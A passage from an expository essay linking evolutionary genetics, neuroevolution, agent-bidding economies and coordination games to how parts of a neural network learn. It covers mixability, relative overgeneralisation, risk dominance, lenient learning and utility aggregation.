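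The sum Σⱼ yⱼwᵢⱼ is the allele's mixability, its average fitness over the partners it currently meets. *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm* (Meir and Parkes, 2015) gives a numerical example with three alleles of one gene and two of the other. The fitness differences are too large to count as weak selection, but the rule is still exact for one generation because the population starts from a product distribution.

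| | With b₁ (40%) | With b₂ (60%) | Mixability | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 25% | 17.4% |
| a₂ | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.32 | 25% | 32.8% |
| a₃ | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 50% | 49.8% |

The mean fitness at the start is 1.005. Each allele's share is multiplied by its mixability divided by this mean, so the share of a₂ grows by nearly a third and that of a₃ falls slightly. The share of b₁, which has a mixability of 1.275, rises from 40% to 50.7%. After one generation the mean fitness is 1.1012. The population moves toward the pair a₂b₁, which has the highest fitness in the table, because a₂ is the best a allele with either b allele and b₁ is the better b allele with any of the three a alleles.

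### What selection for mixability achieves

Meir and Parkes accept the connection between genes and learning, but they show that the product distribution does not last. In their example, the pair a₂b₂ makes up 17.0% of the second generation when the genes recombine freely, compared with the 16.2% expected if the genes were independent. Selection creates this correlation because replacing b₁ with b₂ reduces the fitness of a₂ by only a fifth but that of a₁ by half. Recombination breaks up such correlations, and Nagylaki's theorem holds only when selection is weak relative to recombination, a condition that Chastain and colleagues omit.

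Without it, the learning rule and the population can end in different places. Take these fitnesses, all within 1% of one another:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1.01 | 1 |
| a₂ | 1 | 1.005 |

Suppose a₁ and b₁ each start with a share of 32%. The mixability of a₁ is then 1.0032 and that of a₂ is 1.0034, so the multiplicative rule favours the second allele of each gene until the whole population has a₂b₂. This problem, in which averaging over partners favours the inferior pair, is called relative overgeneralisation. But if the genes recombine at a rate of only 5%, the whole population ends up with a₁b₁. Successful pairs then mostly pass to offspring intact, so a₁ is paired with b₁ more often than the mixability calculation assumes.

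The connection still holds in another form. Meir and Parkes score each allele by the average fitness of the organisms that actually carry it. If selection comes before recombination, the allele's share changes in proportion to that score in every generation, regardless of the fitnesses and the recombination rate. However, the scores depend on which alleles currently occur together, and the shares alone do not determine that.

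They also dispute what the process achieves. Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithms, games, and evolution*, described each gene as maximising its cumulative expected fitness plus the entropy of its allele shares, a measure of diversity. The claim comes from a bound on each gene's average regret, here its shortfall against the best fixed allele. But a player at a Nash equilibrium has no regret, so average regret shrinks towards zero once a population settles at any equilibrium, good or bad. Convergence alone therefore guarantees the supposed maximum, even at the worst local peak in the fitness table. In simulations with 1,000 random tables, each pairing eight alleles of one gene with five of another, most populations did not reach the best pair.

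The process also does not preserve diversity for long. Chastain and colleagues proved that random fitness tables can be expected to contain a great many equilibria at which several alleles of each gene survive. In *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity*, Mehta, Panageas and Piliouras (2014) compare such an equilibrium to a coin standing on its edge, which the slightest disturbance tips over. They prove that, for two genes and a table with no two equal entries in any row or column, almost every starting point leads to a single allele for each gene. They also point out that mixability describes only one step, because an allele that mixes well with its current partners may mix badly with later ones.

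Copying whole organisms would have one advantage over recombining their genes. In Edhan and Hellman's *Game changing mutation* (2025), an infinite asexual population, whose offspring inherit the complete set of alleles, converges to the fittest combination available. With full recombination, fitness also rises steadily, but only until the population reaches a combination that no change in a single gene can improve. A new mutation adds a possible allele for one gene, and the population leaves this equilibrium only if that allele raises fitness alongside the alleles already in place. Two mutations that are useful only together can therefore fail to spread.

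Recombination puts each allele into many combinations with other alleles. In the models of *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution* (2020), alleles that do well across the existing combinations are also the most likely to do well across the far larger number of combinations that no organism has yet carried. A part selected this way depends less on which other parts accompany it.

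Neural network researchers borrowed this idea for dropout, a training method that switches off a random selection of neurons at each step, often half of those in the hidden layers. Nitish Srivastava, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues write in *Dropout* (2014) that one of their motivations was a theory by Livnat and others about the role of sex in evolution. A neuron that may lose any of its partners at the next step has to be useful with many different subsets of them. Dropout keeps the random change of partners, but no neurons breed or die, and the weights still change by gradient descent.

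### Conflict within the genome

Genes play a common-interest game only if inheritance is fair. In Edhan and Hellman's model, each parent's allele has the same chance of reaching an offspring, so an allele can spread only by making its carriers fitter. Animals usually have two copies of each gene, and each copy normally gets into half of the eggs or sperm, but some genes get into more than half, which is called meiotic drive. In house mice, for example, a stretch of chromosome called the t haplotype disables sperm that lack it. A male with one copy typically passes it to 90% or more of his offspring, although males with two copies are sterile or die before birth.

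A short calculation shows how much damage such a gene can do. Suppose a rare driving allele reaches a fraction k of its carriers' offspring instead of one half, and reduces the number of those offspring by a fraction c. The number of copies then changes in each generation by the factor

2k(1 − c).

At k = 0.9 this is above 1 for any c below about 0.44, so the allele spreads even if it reduces its carriers' offspring by 40%.

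A gene on a different chromosome reaches half of the offspring whether or not the driver biases its own transmission, so it shares the loss and gains nothing. If a fraction q of the population carries an active driver, a gene that suppresses it saves its carriers a loss of about qc on average, and can spread if suppression itself causes a smaller loss. Selection for suppressors is therefore weak while the driver is rare and grows stronger as it becomes common.

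Egbert Leigh made this argument in *Adaptation and Diversity* (1971), where he compared the genome to a parliament in which each gene acts in its own interest, but the others combine against one whose actions harm them. Thomas Scott and Stuart West tested the comparison with mathematical models and simulations in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (2019). They found that genes that distort an organism's traits are more likely to be suppressed, and to be suppressed sooner, when they do more harm. Selection on these genes also tends to make them more harmful, and so more likely to be suppressed. The interest of the majority usually prevailed over small groups of genes, so organisms behaved much as if their genes agreed. Mild distortion can still persist, because suppressing it brings little benefit.

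Ordinary gradient descent has no equivalent of meiotic drive because it has a single loss. The reversed learning rules that Ninou and colleagues studied come closer, since their linear networks could tolerate a minority of such rules. This only loosely resembles a parliamentary majority, though, because the other weights were just reducing the loss and no suppressors evolved.

### Neurons and weights with their own fitness

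Neuroevolution trains neural networks by variation and selection instead of gradients. The usual method was to breed complete networks, but from the 1990s some researchers applied selection directly to the parts of a network. SANE (Symbiotic, Adaptive Neuro-Evolution), which David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen presented in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Symbiotic Evolution* (1996), bred individual neurons.

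Each member of SANE's population is one hidden neuron, with a list of its connections to inputs and outputs and their weights. The program builds a network from a handful of randomly drawn neurons and measures how well the network performs. It repeats this until each neuron has been in several networks, then gives each neuron the average score of those networks. The best neurons reproduce by exchanging parts of their lists, with occasional random changes. A neuron's score is thus an estimate of its mixability, based on a sample of partners.

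Drawing all the neurons from one pool favours specialists up to a point. Suppose a network needs one neuron of type L and one of type R, and scores 1 if it has both and 0 otherwise. If a share x of the pool is of type L, an L neuron is paired with an R neuron with probability 1 − x, and an R neuron is paired with an L neuron with probability x. The rarer type therefore scores higher on average, so selection keeps both types and moves the pool towards equal shares. But at equal shares, half of all random pairs contain two neurons of the same type, so the average score is only 1/2. The two self-driving taxis in Emmons and colleagues' example have the same difficulty when both must toss a coin.

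Moriarty and Miikkulainen tested SANE on pole balancing, in which the network pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. SANE found working networks 9 to 16 times faster than the Adaptive Heuristic Critic, an early reinforcement learning method. It was about twice as fast as Q-learning, another reinforcement learning method, and GENITOR, which evolved complete networks. Guessing weights at random can solve the task with one pole, so later researchers moved on to a cart with two poles of different lengths.

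A natural way to avoid wasted pairings is to give each position in the network its own pool. Faustino Gomez and Miikkulainen did this in a successor to SANE called Enforced SubPopulations (ESP). In the example with two types, one pool can then fill with L neurons and the other with R neurons, so that every network works.

CoSyNE (Cooperative Synapse Neuroevolution), which Gomez, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Miikkulainen described in *Accelerated Neural Evolution through Cooperatively Coevolved Synapses* (2008), applies selection to single weights. Every connection has a pool of candidate values, and taking one value from each pool gives a complete network. The program tests these networks, breeds the best and uses their offspring to replace the worst. It then shuffles the values within each pool, so that each value is combined with different values from the other pools in the next round.

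On the two-pole task, CoSyNE needed about 950 trial networks on average when the network received the speeds of the cart and poles, compared with about 3,800 for ESP and 12,600 for SANE. CMA-ES, which varies all the weights together and learns which should change jointly, needed slightly fewer, about 900. When the network did not receive the speeds and had to infer them, CoSyNE needed about 3,400 and CMA-ES about 6,100. Selection on single weights could therefore match or beat selection on whole sets of weights, at least for networks that are tiny by today's standards.

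Later neuroevolution mostly returned to evolving complete networks. NEAT, which Kenneth Stanley and Miikkulainen introduced in 2002, evolves the connections of whole networks along with their weights. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and Uber scaled up evolutionary methods to networks with up to millions of weights, and they also varied and scored all the weights of a network together. CoDeepNEAT, also from 2017, applies SANE's scoring rule to modules instead of single neurons. It keeps one population of modules and another of blueprints for combining them, and gives each module the average score of the networks that contain it. Gradient descent trains the weights inside the modules.

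### Bidders that pay one another

Scoring a part by its average result over many teams works only if the teams can be reshuffled and tested repeatedly. Another approach lets the parts pay one another, so that each has an income from its own transactions. John Holland, who pioneered genetic algorithms, proposed an early version, the bucket brigade, in the 1980s. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020), agents bid for the right to act on the current state of a problem. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted just before it.

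Suppose three agents have to act in turn to complete a task, and only the last action brings a reward, of 0.8. If the last agent bids 0.3, it pays 0.3 to the second agent and keeps 0.5. A rival that can perform the same final step would still profit from bidding 0.4, so competition drives the price up towards 0.8. The second agent then earns nearly 0.8 for producing a state that others will bid for, and can itself bid more. Over many attempts, the reward passes back to the first agent, although no agent knows the whole plan. If an agent leads the system into a useless state, no other agent pays for it.

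Baum (1996), in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, added a stricter form of selection. In his Hayek machine, the price of an agent's turn comes to approximate the future reward from using that agent. New agents enter only if they can expect to do better than their direct competitors, and agents that run out of money disappear. The machine learned to copy a stack of blocks, a task that involved problems like the Towers of Hanoi. Baum (1999), in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, reported that the machine could efficiently solve arbitrary problems of this type when given simple features and intermediate rewards.

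Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, started from random computer code and evolved programs that solved hard problems together. Their economy has two basic rules: everything has an owner, and agents cannot create money by trading. If they could, an agent might grow rich, and so survive, without contributing to any reward.

Schmidhuber applied the idea to networks in 1989, in a neural bucket brigade whose payments were changes in weights. Chang and colleagues knew of no proof that any of these schemes leads to the best joint decisions, and set out to design a scheme with that guarantee.

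An agent should bid its Q-value, the total reward to expect if it acts now and the system chooses optimally from then on. If all agents bid their Q-values, the highest bidder is always the best one to act. Under Holland's rule, however, the winner pays its own bid, so it gains by bidding as little as it can while still winning.

Chang and colleagues therefore use a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose winning is worth 0.8 to an agent and its best rival bids 0.6. The agent wins with any bid above 0.6 and pays 0.6, so it gains nothing by bidding less than 0.8. If the rival bids 0.9, the agent can win only by paying 0.9, which is more than winning is worth. An agent thus does best by bidding its true value, whatever the others bid.

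In a sequence of auctions, the value of winning depends on later bids:

earnings = reward + γ × (next winning bid) − price paid.

Here γ is a discount factor, like δ in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If every other agent bids its Q-values, an agent's income from winning equals its own Q-value, so it should bid that too. The right bids therefore form a Nash equilibrium, but worse equilibria also exist.

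Suppose winning is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing, and the second could win only by paying 100. Neither gains by changing its bid, so the agent that values winning less is the one that acts. The agent that acted before them receives 100 for a state worth at most 2. Because the seller receives the highest bid and the buyer pays only the second-highest, the difference is new money, and Chang and colleagues call the resulting inflation a market bubble.

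The remedy is to give every action at least two agents that can perform it, called clones. At the intended equilibrium the clones make the same bid, so the highest and second-highest bids are equal and no money is created. Competition between clones also penalizes an agent that bids too high or too low.

In practice the agents drew their bids at random from learned distributions, so clones rarely bid exactly the same amount and it mattered which bid changed hands. Chang and colleagues compared three payment rules on a chain of six states, where only reaching the far right end brought a reward, of 0.8:

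| Payment rule | Winner pays | Previous winner receives | Result without clones | Result with clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | Highest bid | Highest bid | Bids near zero | Reward spreads back along the chain |
| Vickrey | Second-highest | Highest | Bubbles | Bubbles |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | Second-highest | Second-highest | Bids near zero | Bids closest to Q-values, fastest learning |

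In the bubbles, the agent for moving left outbid the agent for moving right, although only moving right led to the reward. When each sale creates money, agents can profit from selling the same few states back and forth. Without clones, the credit-conserving rule failed because it paid sellers too little. A seller received only the runner-up's bid, which was low because the runner-up had little use for the state, so almost none of the final reward reached the agents at the start of the chain.

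That rule can also trap the system in an inferior routine. In another test, agent 0 could move from state 1 to state 0 for a reward of 0.5, and agent 1 could move back for the same reward. Agent 1 could also stay in state 1 and collect 0.3 each time. Alternating earns the system more. But in state 0, agent 0's only move leads to endless penalties, so it bids nothing there and agent 1 wins the auction at a price of zero. Agent 0 can therefore expect 0.5 for leaving state 1 and nothing from the next sale. Agent 1 can expect 0.3 for staying, plus 0.5 from the next sale, because agent 0 is the runner-up in state 1 and bids 0.5. Ignoring discounting, agent 1 bids 0.8, wins every time, and the system earns only 0.3 per step. With clones, a second copy of agent 1 also bid in state 0, so agent 0 received a proper price for moving there, and the system learned to do better.

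In a grid world with two rooms, the bidders were ready-made routines for opening a door and for reaching a green or a blue square. When the reward moved from green to blue, a market with the right payments adapted faster than a single network trained to choose among the same routines, and fewer of the market's weights changed. Chang and colleagues suggest that learning from local payments makes the parts less dependent on one another, though they averaged this test over only three runs.

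They liken ordinary training to a command economy, in which one central objective determines every correction. Their market has no central objective, but only because its designers fixed the ownership, the payment rule and the clones in advance. Even then, they prove that good bids are an equilibrium, but not that learning agents will find it.

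## Why selection can settle on an inferior outcome

In the stag hunt game, the efficient outcome is an equilibrium, yet selection often leads away from it. Two hunters decide separately whether to go after a stag or a hare. Catching the stag takes both of them and is worth 4 to each. A hunter can catch a hare alone, which is worth 3, but gets nothing by going after the stag alone.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
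|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Joint stag hunting and joint hare hunting are both Nash equilibria, and both players prefer the stag. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, neither player can gain by exploiting a cooperative partner. The only obstacle is that hunting stag isn't worthwhile unless the partner does it too.

### Risk dominance

Suppose hunters in a large population meet at random and a share x of them hunt stag. A stag hunter averages 4x and a hare hunter gets 3, so stag hunting spreads only if x is above 3/4. A population that starts with 70% stag hunters ends up with none. Its average payoff starts at 2.86, dips to about 2.44 and ends at 3, although it would be 4 if everyone hunted stag.

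Assortment helps less here than in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a hunter is paired with its own type with probability r and with a random member of the population otherwise. Very rare stag hunters then get an average payoff of about 4r, so they can invade a population of hare hunters only if r is above 3/4, compared with 1/3 for cooperators among defectors.

In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten gave a test for which of two such equilibria is safer. A player who switches alone loses 1 if both were hunting stag and 3 if both were hunting hare. Multiplying the two players' losses gives 1 for stag and 9 for hare. The equilibrium with the larger product is called risk-dominant. Here that is hare hunting, even though it gives both players less. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant action is the one that does better on average against a partner who chooses by coin toss.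 Stag averages 2 against that partner, and hare gets 3.

### Rare errors

Random mistakes can move a population from one equilibrium to the other, but not necessarily to the better one. Two papers from 1993, one by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob and the other by Peyton Young, showed that in two-by-two games such mistakes eventually tend to move the population to the risk-dominant equilibrium, even when the other one is better.

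A simplified version of their models has ten hunters. In each round, every hunter chooses the best reply to what the others did in the previous round, but has a 1% chance of choosing the other option by mistake. If all ten hunt stag, three simultaneous mistakes are enough to make hare the better choice for most of them, and the whole group soon switches. That happens about once in 8,800 rounds. If all ten hunt hare, a switch to stag requires eight simultaneous mistakes, which happen about once in 230 trillion rounds. The group therefore spends almost all its time hunting hare. As mistakes become rarer, the share of time spent at the risk-dominant equilibrium approaches one. Game theorists call such an equilibrium stochastically stable.

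These results describe the very long run. With 100 hunters, even the easier switch, from stag to hare, would take more than 10²⁶ rounds on average, so over any realistic period the group stays where it started. Players in the model of Kandori and colleagues respond to the population's current behaviour, while players in Young's model sample from a record of recent play, which requires some memory.

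Because the components of an ordinary network share one payoff, the better equilibrium is always risk-dominant when there are two players with two actions each. Suppose both players receive a at the better equilibrium, d at the worse one, and b or c when they fail to coordinate. A player who alone leaves the better equilibrium loses a − b or a − c, and one who alone leaves the worse equilibrium loses d − b or d − c. Since a is larger than d, both losses are larger at the better equilibrium. A population that starts close enough to the worse equilibrium can still end there, as happened in Meir and Parkes's table of fitnesses. The better equilibrium has the advantage in these games, but it can lose that advantage when each player has three actions.

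### The climbing game

Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier introduced the climbing game in 1998 to test learning algorithms. Both players receive the number in the cell.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best payoff is 11, which the players get when both play A. Suppose each player starts out knowing nothing about the other and scores each action by its average payoff against a partner who picks at random. The row player's averages are −6.3 for A, −5.7 for B and 1.7 for C, and the column player's are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both players therefore favour C, which gives them a payoff of 5.

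They can then improve by taking turns. If the row player moves first, the best reply to C is B, which raises the payoff to 6. The column player's best reply to B is also B, which raises it to 7. Neither can now gain by changing alone, so they stay at 7. Each step raised the payoff for both players, but the result is still 4 below the best outcome.

Action A is at a disadvantage because it does badly with the wrong partner. If the partner plays only A or C, A is the row player's best choice when the partner plays it more than 5/16 (about 31%) of the time. If the partner also plays B one time in ten, the threshold rises to 47%. This is another case of relative overgeneralisation, which comes from averaging over partners. It can therefore also affect both SANE's neurons and alleles selected for mixability.

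*An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Wiegand, 2003) studies the problem in programs that evolve the parts of a solution in separate populations. Its model has two infinitely large populations, one for each part of the solution. Each candidate part is scored by its average payoff over all partners in the other population, and its share of its own population then changes according to a replicator equation.

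Wiegand proved that a pair of parts is a stable resting point whenever its payoff is the highest in both its row and its column of the payoff table. The best pair always meets this condition, but several worse pairs may meet it too. The model assumes infinite populations in which every part meets every partner, so a bad result is not due to chance. Under the same assumptions, an algorithm that selects complete solutions would find the best one.

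To see which resting point attracts the populations, Wiegand used tables with eight options for each part and two peaks, one of 100 and one of 75. He varied the width of the higher peak and ran the model from thousands of random starting mixtures. The populations always ended at one of the two peaks, and more of them ended at the lower one as the higher one narrowed.

The averages in his tables explain why. When the high peak covers 44% of the table, the option that can reach 100 has an average of 68 against a random partner, and the option that can reach 75 has an average of 57.5. When the high peak covers only 5%, the first average falls to 29.6 and the second stays at 57.5. The best available result is still 100, but it adds little to the average by which a part is scored.

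Selection can also settle on an inferior outcome because of how the problem is divided. In another of Wiegand's proofs, a string of ones and zeros loses points for every 1 it contains, unless it is all ones, which earns the top score. Separate populations evolve different pieces of the string. Changing one piece to all ones lowers the score while any other piece contains a 0, so the simple algorithm he analysed rejects the change, just as neither weight could leave (0, 0) alone in the two-weight example. If the problem consists of many short strings scored this way, an algorithm that mutates the whole solution can solve it in a reasonable time. But if the division splits even one of the short strings, separate populations cannot solve it without a lucky start.

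Parts that work with many partners are useful when those partners change. In *Robustness in Cooperative Coevolution*, Wiegand and Potter suggest that cooperative coevolutionary algorithms do well at training teams because they find behaviour that is good, though not necessarily optimal, and that holds up when other team members change. Dropout deliberately puts neurons under similar pressure. Whether settling for such behaviour counts as a failure depends on whether the partners will change.

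### Scoring by the best partner

In the climbing game, the players could instead score each action by its highest payoff across the partner's possible actions. The row player's scores are then 11, 7 and 5, and the column player's are 11, 7 and 6. Both choose A and receive 11.

Finding the best partner requires trying several. Suppose each action meets a few random partners and keeps only its best result. The row player's expected scores are:

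| Partners tried | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 3.5 |

With two partners, the row player does equally well with A or C, while the column player still prefers C. With three partners, both players prefer A.

*Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* recounts two proofs about this method in models with infinite populations. Liviu Panait proved that two populations converge to the best pair, provided there is only one, when each part is scored by its best result over all partners and the winners of small tournaments reproduce. Panait, Karl Tuyls and Sean Luke then proved a weaker version for parts that meet only N random partners. For any accepted chance of failure, some N is large enough, but that number may be impractical because each additional partner requires another trial of the complete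 solution. In the same paper, an algorithm built directly on this theory got stuck in local optima when it used too few partners, and it needed many more trials than a standard method.

Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013) argue in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning* that the extra trials matter mostly at the beginning. Early on, a low reward often only means the partner was trying an action it will soon abandon, so a learner should ignore it. Once the partner has settled around one action, further trials add little information. They tested this on a problem with a broad peak of 950 and a narrow one of 1,050. The average result was 960 with one partner per trial and 1,042 with nine, the best fixed number. Using ten partners for the first five rounds and two after that gave an average of 1,047 with the same total number of trials.

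Noisy rewards make lenience risky. Suppose joint B in the climbing game gives a reward of 14 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its average is still 7. A learner that remembers only the best reward will rate B at 14 and prefer it to A's reliable 11. To avoid this, Panait and colleagues' learners become less lenient with experience. Each learner stores two numbers for every action, an estimate of its value and a "temperature" that falls whenever the learner takes the action. The learner always updates the estimate after a reward above it. It usually ignores a lower reward while the temperature is high, but usually updates the estimate with one once the temperature is low.

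In a version of the game with noise in every cell, both learners at first overestimated B and played it often. Playing B often lowered its temperature, so its low rewards began to count and its estimated value fell towards 7. The learners then tried other actions, and A, which still had a high temperature, came out ahead.

In runs of 7,500 moves, 992 of 1,000 reached joint A in the original game, and 999 did when only joint B was noisy. With noise everywhere, 935 did, compared with about 400 for an earlier method that also favours the highest rewards. The experiments involved only two learners with three actions, and Panait and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for hundreds of learners.

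Gradient descent has no comparable lenience, because it does not try a weight with several partners and keep the best result.

### Networks that choose between equilibria

Separately trained networks also tend to settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium. In *Deep Learning to Play Games*, Condorelli and Furlan (2024) trained one network as the row player and another as the column player, using new random games at each training step. Both networks received the complete payoff table and gave a probability for each action. Training reduced each network's regret, which here means the payoff it lost in that game by not playing the best reply to the other network. The networks almost never played the same game twice, and training did not reward them for influencing later games.

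After about a billion two-by-two games, the networks played close to a Nash equilibrium in nearly all new ones. In games with several equilibria, they chose the risk-dominant one more than 99% of the time. After two billion three-by-three games, the figure was 81%, under Harsanyi and Selten's more elaborate definition of risk dominance for larger games. These percentages exclude games in which the networks did not come close to any equilibrium.

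The risk-dominant equilibrium is often also the better one for both players, so the informative games are those in which another equilibrium is better for both. In those games, the networks chose the risk-dominant equilibrium 99% of the time when there were two actions and 66% of the time when there were three.

A plausible reason is that neither network can predict the other early in training, so each learns to do well as if the other chose by coin toss. In symmetric two-by-two games, the best reply to a coin toss is the risk-dominant action. Once both networks lean toward that action, it remains the best reply for each.

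Condorelli and Furlan compare their result with two earlier experiments. Selten and colleagues had students write programs to play arbitrary games and revise them after several rounds of competition, and the programs favoured the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Terje Lensberg and Klaus Schenk-Hoppé let a population of rules mutate and reproduce according to success, and the population favoured the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-by-two games. Students can reason about which outcome both sides would want, but selection rewards rules only for how well they have done against the existing population.

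In the student paper *Learning Correlated Equilibrium Via Neural Network Regret Minimisation*, Sampat (2026) tried to give such networks a preference for the better equilibrium in advance. The networks first played two million stag hunts in which the stag was always worth 5, while the hare's value started at 1 and rose gradually to 4.5. By the end of this stage, they chose the better equilibrium in 99.5% of test games in which it differed from the risk-dominant one.

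When the networks went on to three million random games, the share of conflicting stag hunts in which they chose the better equilibrium soon fell to zero. They often randomised between the two actions instead of reverting to the risk-dominant equilibrium. Afterwards, in three of 16 standard games, they still chose the better equilibrium over the risk-dominant one.

This shows that the preference was fragile, but it is weaker evidence about what would have replaced it. Sampat's networks trained on a few hundred times fewer random games than Condorelli and Furlan's, and at the end of training their average regret was still 14% of a game's payoff range. Sampat counted play as an equilibrium only when regret was below 1%. The three exceptions also come from a single training run.

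Both experiments concern complete networks, each with its own payoff. The components within each network shared a loss and together learned to play well. The experiments therefore show what can happen between separately trained networks, and are only indirect evidence about the parts of a single network.

### Changing the reward

In a second experiment, Sampat gave each network a private signal that recommended its part of the joint action with the highest total payoff. When trained on ordinary regret, the networks mostly learned to ignore the signals. Sampat then changed the loss to the amount a network could gain by deviating from its signal, given how the other network responded to its own signal. With this loss, the networks learned to follow the signals, including in coordination games they had not seen. But the program that generated the signals had already computed the efficient outcome,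 so the networks only had to learn to follow them.

Difference rewards are a more common remedy, and they need no one to know the best outcome. Instead of the team's payoff G, each player receives the difference its own action makes:

D = G(actual actions) − G(same actions, with the player's own replaced by a default).

Suppose 100 players each contribute a random amount to a total. A player can learn little about its own contribution from the total, because the other 99 contributions also vary. Subtracting the total that would have resulted without the player removes this noise completely. In more complex cases, it removes part of the noise. Difference rewards use this subtraction, so they help with credit assignment.

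In *A Replicator Dynamics Analysis of Difference Evaluation Functions*, Colby and Tumer (2015) examine whether difference rewards also help against relative overgeneralisation. In their version, the default is the average over all the player's actions, and they add a constant to keep the rewards positive. They prove that if the action needed for the best outcome currently scores below average, its share in the next generation is larger with difference rewards than with the team payoff.

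This is true, but their equations imply that the share still shrinks. At any given moment, difference rewards add the same amount to every action's score, which keeps the ranking the same and weakens selection between the actions. In the climbing game, with equal starting shares and 30 added to every payoff to avoid negative numbers, the row player's share of A falls in one generation from 33.3% to 29.7% under the team payoff and to 31.0% under difference rewards. The share of C grows in both cases.

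The equilibria also stay the same, because the amount subtracted from a player's payoff does not depend on that player's action. Joint B is therefore still an equilibrium of the climbing game, and a player who switches from it to A alone still loses. Difference rewards measure each player's contribution more precisely, but reaching a better outcome than joint B requires both players to change their actions.

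### Learners that reach the highest total payoff

Jason Marden, Peyton Young and Lucy Pao published a learning rule in 2014 that escapes such equilibria. The rule is uncoupled, meaning that a learner does not use the other learners' payoffs. The learner also does not observe their actions and reacts only to its own payoff.

Each learner stores an action, the payoff it brought, and a "mood" label that is either content or discontent. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and ε is a small number that the designer chooses.

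A content learner repeats its stored action, but with a very small probability tries another. If its action and payoff both match the stored ones, it changes nothing. Otherwise, it stores the new action and payoff u, then becomes content with probability ε^(1−u), which increases with the payoff, and discontent otherwise. A discontent learner picks an action at random in every round, stores the action and its payoff, and becomes content or stays discontent by the same rule.

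In the climbing game, adding 30 to the payoffs and dividing by 50 turns 11 into 0.82 and 7 into 0.74. When both learners are discontent, they are about twice as likely to settle together on 11 as on 7 in a given round if ε is 0.01, and about nine times as likely if ε is one in a million. A content learner that tries something new usually changes the other's payoff, which usually makes both discontent and restarts the search. Marden and colleagues proved that as ε approaches zero, the learners spend nearly all their time at the joint action with the highest total payoff.

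The joint action with the highest total payoff need not be a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, that action is joint cooperation, so learners who all follow this rule mostly cooperate, without patience or foresight. They do need some memory, because the stored payoff reflects what their partners did before.

The proof also requires that, whatever everyone is doing, any group of learners can affect the payoff of someone outside the group by changing their own actions. The stag hunt at the start of this section fails this condition because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the partner does. The partner therefore cannot make a content hare hunter discontent.

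Each learner stores only one action, one payoff and one two-valued label. Lenient learning needs two numbers for every action. Plain gradient descent stores only the current value of each weight. Many training algorithms also keep running averages of each weight's past gradients, but they use these to adjust the next step, not to compare the present payoff with an earlier one.

The experimentation takes far more rounds. In the proof, a content learner tries a new action with a probability of at most ε raised to the number of learners. With two learners, that is at most once in 10,000 rounds on average if ε is 0.01, and once in a trillion if ε is one in a million, the value that favours 11 over 7 more strongly. With 100 components and an ε of 0.01, it would be at most once in 10²⁰⁰ rounds. Even small networks have thousands of weights.

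## Efficient outcomes and expected-utility coherence told apart

If training reaches an efficient outcome and every component receives the same payoff, the network acts as an expected-utility maximiser whose utility is that payoff, at least on the inputs that training covers. However, acting as an expected-utility maximiser does not imply that the outcome is efficient. In the climbing game, players stuck at joint B make the same choice every time, which fits a utility function that ranks joint B highest, even though they get 7 and could have had 11.

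The harder case is a network with several agent-like modules that rank outcomes differently, even though a single loss shaped them all. In the examples below, X and Y are two such modules, and each pair of numbers gives an outcome's utility to X, then to Y.

### The argument from efficiency

A policy is a rule that gives a choice, or a probability for each choice, in every situation. The argument that an efficient group must act as one expected-utility maximiser has these premises:

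1. Each part has a utility function and judges policies by their expected utility.
2. All the parts assign the same probabilities to events.
3. The group can mix policies, for example by tossing a coin to decide which of two to follow.
4. The group's policy is efficient, even when compared with mixtures.
5. The group chooses one policy for all situations together.

Each policy is a point on a graph with X's expected utility on one axis and Y's on the other. Because the group can mix policies, every point on the straight line between two available points is also available, so the points form a convex shape. The efficient policies lie on its upper right edge. Any point on that edge lies on a straight line that has the whole shape on one side. Along this line the sum aE[Uₓ] + bE[Uᵧ] is constant for some non-negative weights a and b, and no available policy has a higher sum. Since the parts share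 their probabilities, this sum is the expected value of the single function aUₓ + bUᵧ, so an efficient group policy maximises the expected value of one utility function.

The conclusion is weaker where the edge is straight. All the policies along a straight stretch have the same weighted sum, so the sum cannot explain why the group prefers one of them to another. If the group chooses separately in each situation, the argument gives a pair of weights for each situation, and these pairs may differ.

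### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In 1955 John Harsanyi derived the same weighted sum from different assumptions. He built on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with known probabilities. An agent's ranking of lotteries fits expected-utility maximisation exactly when it satisfies four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent ranks at least one as no worse than the other.
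- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still prefers A to B when each comes with the same chance of getting C instead.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixtures of A and C are better than B and others are worse.

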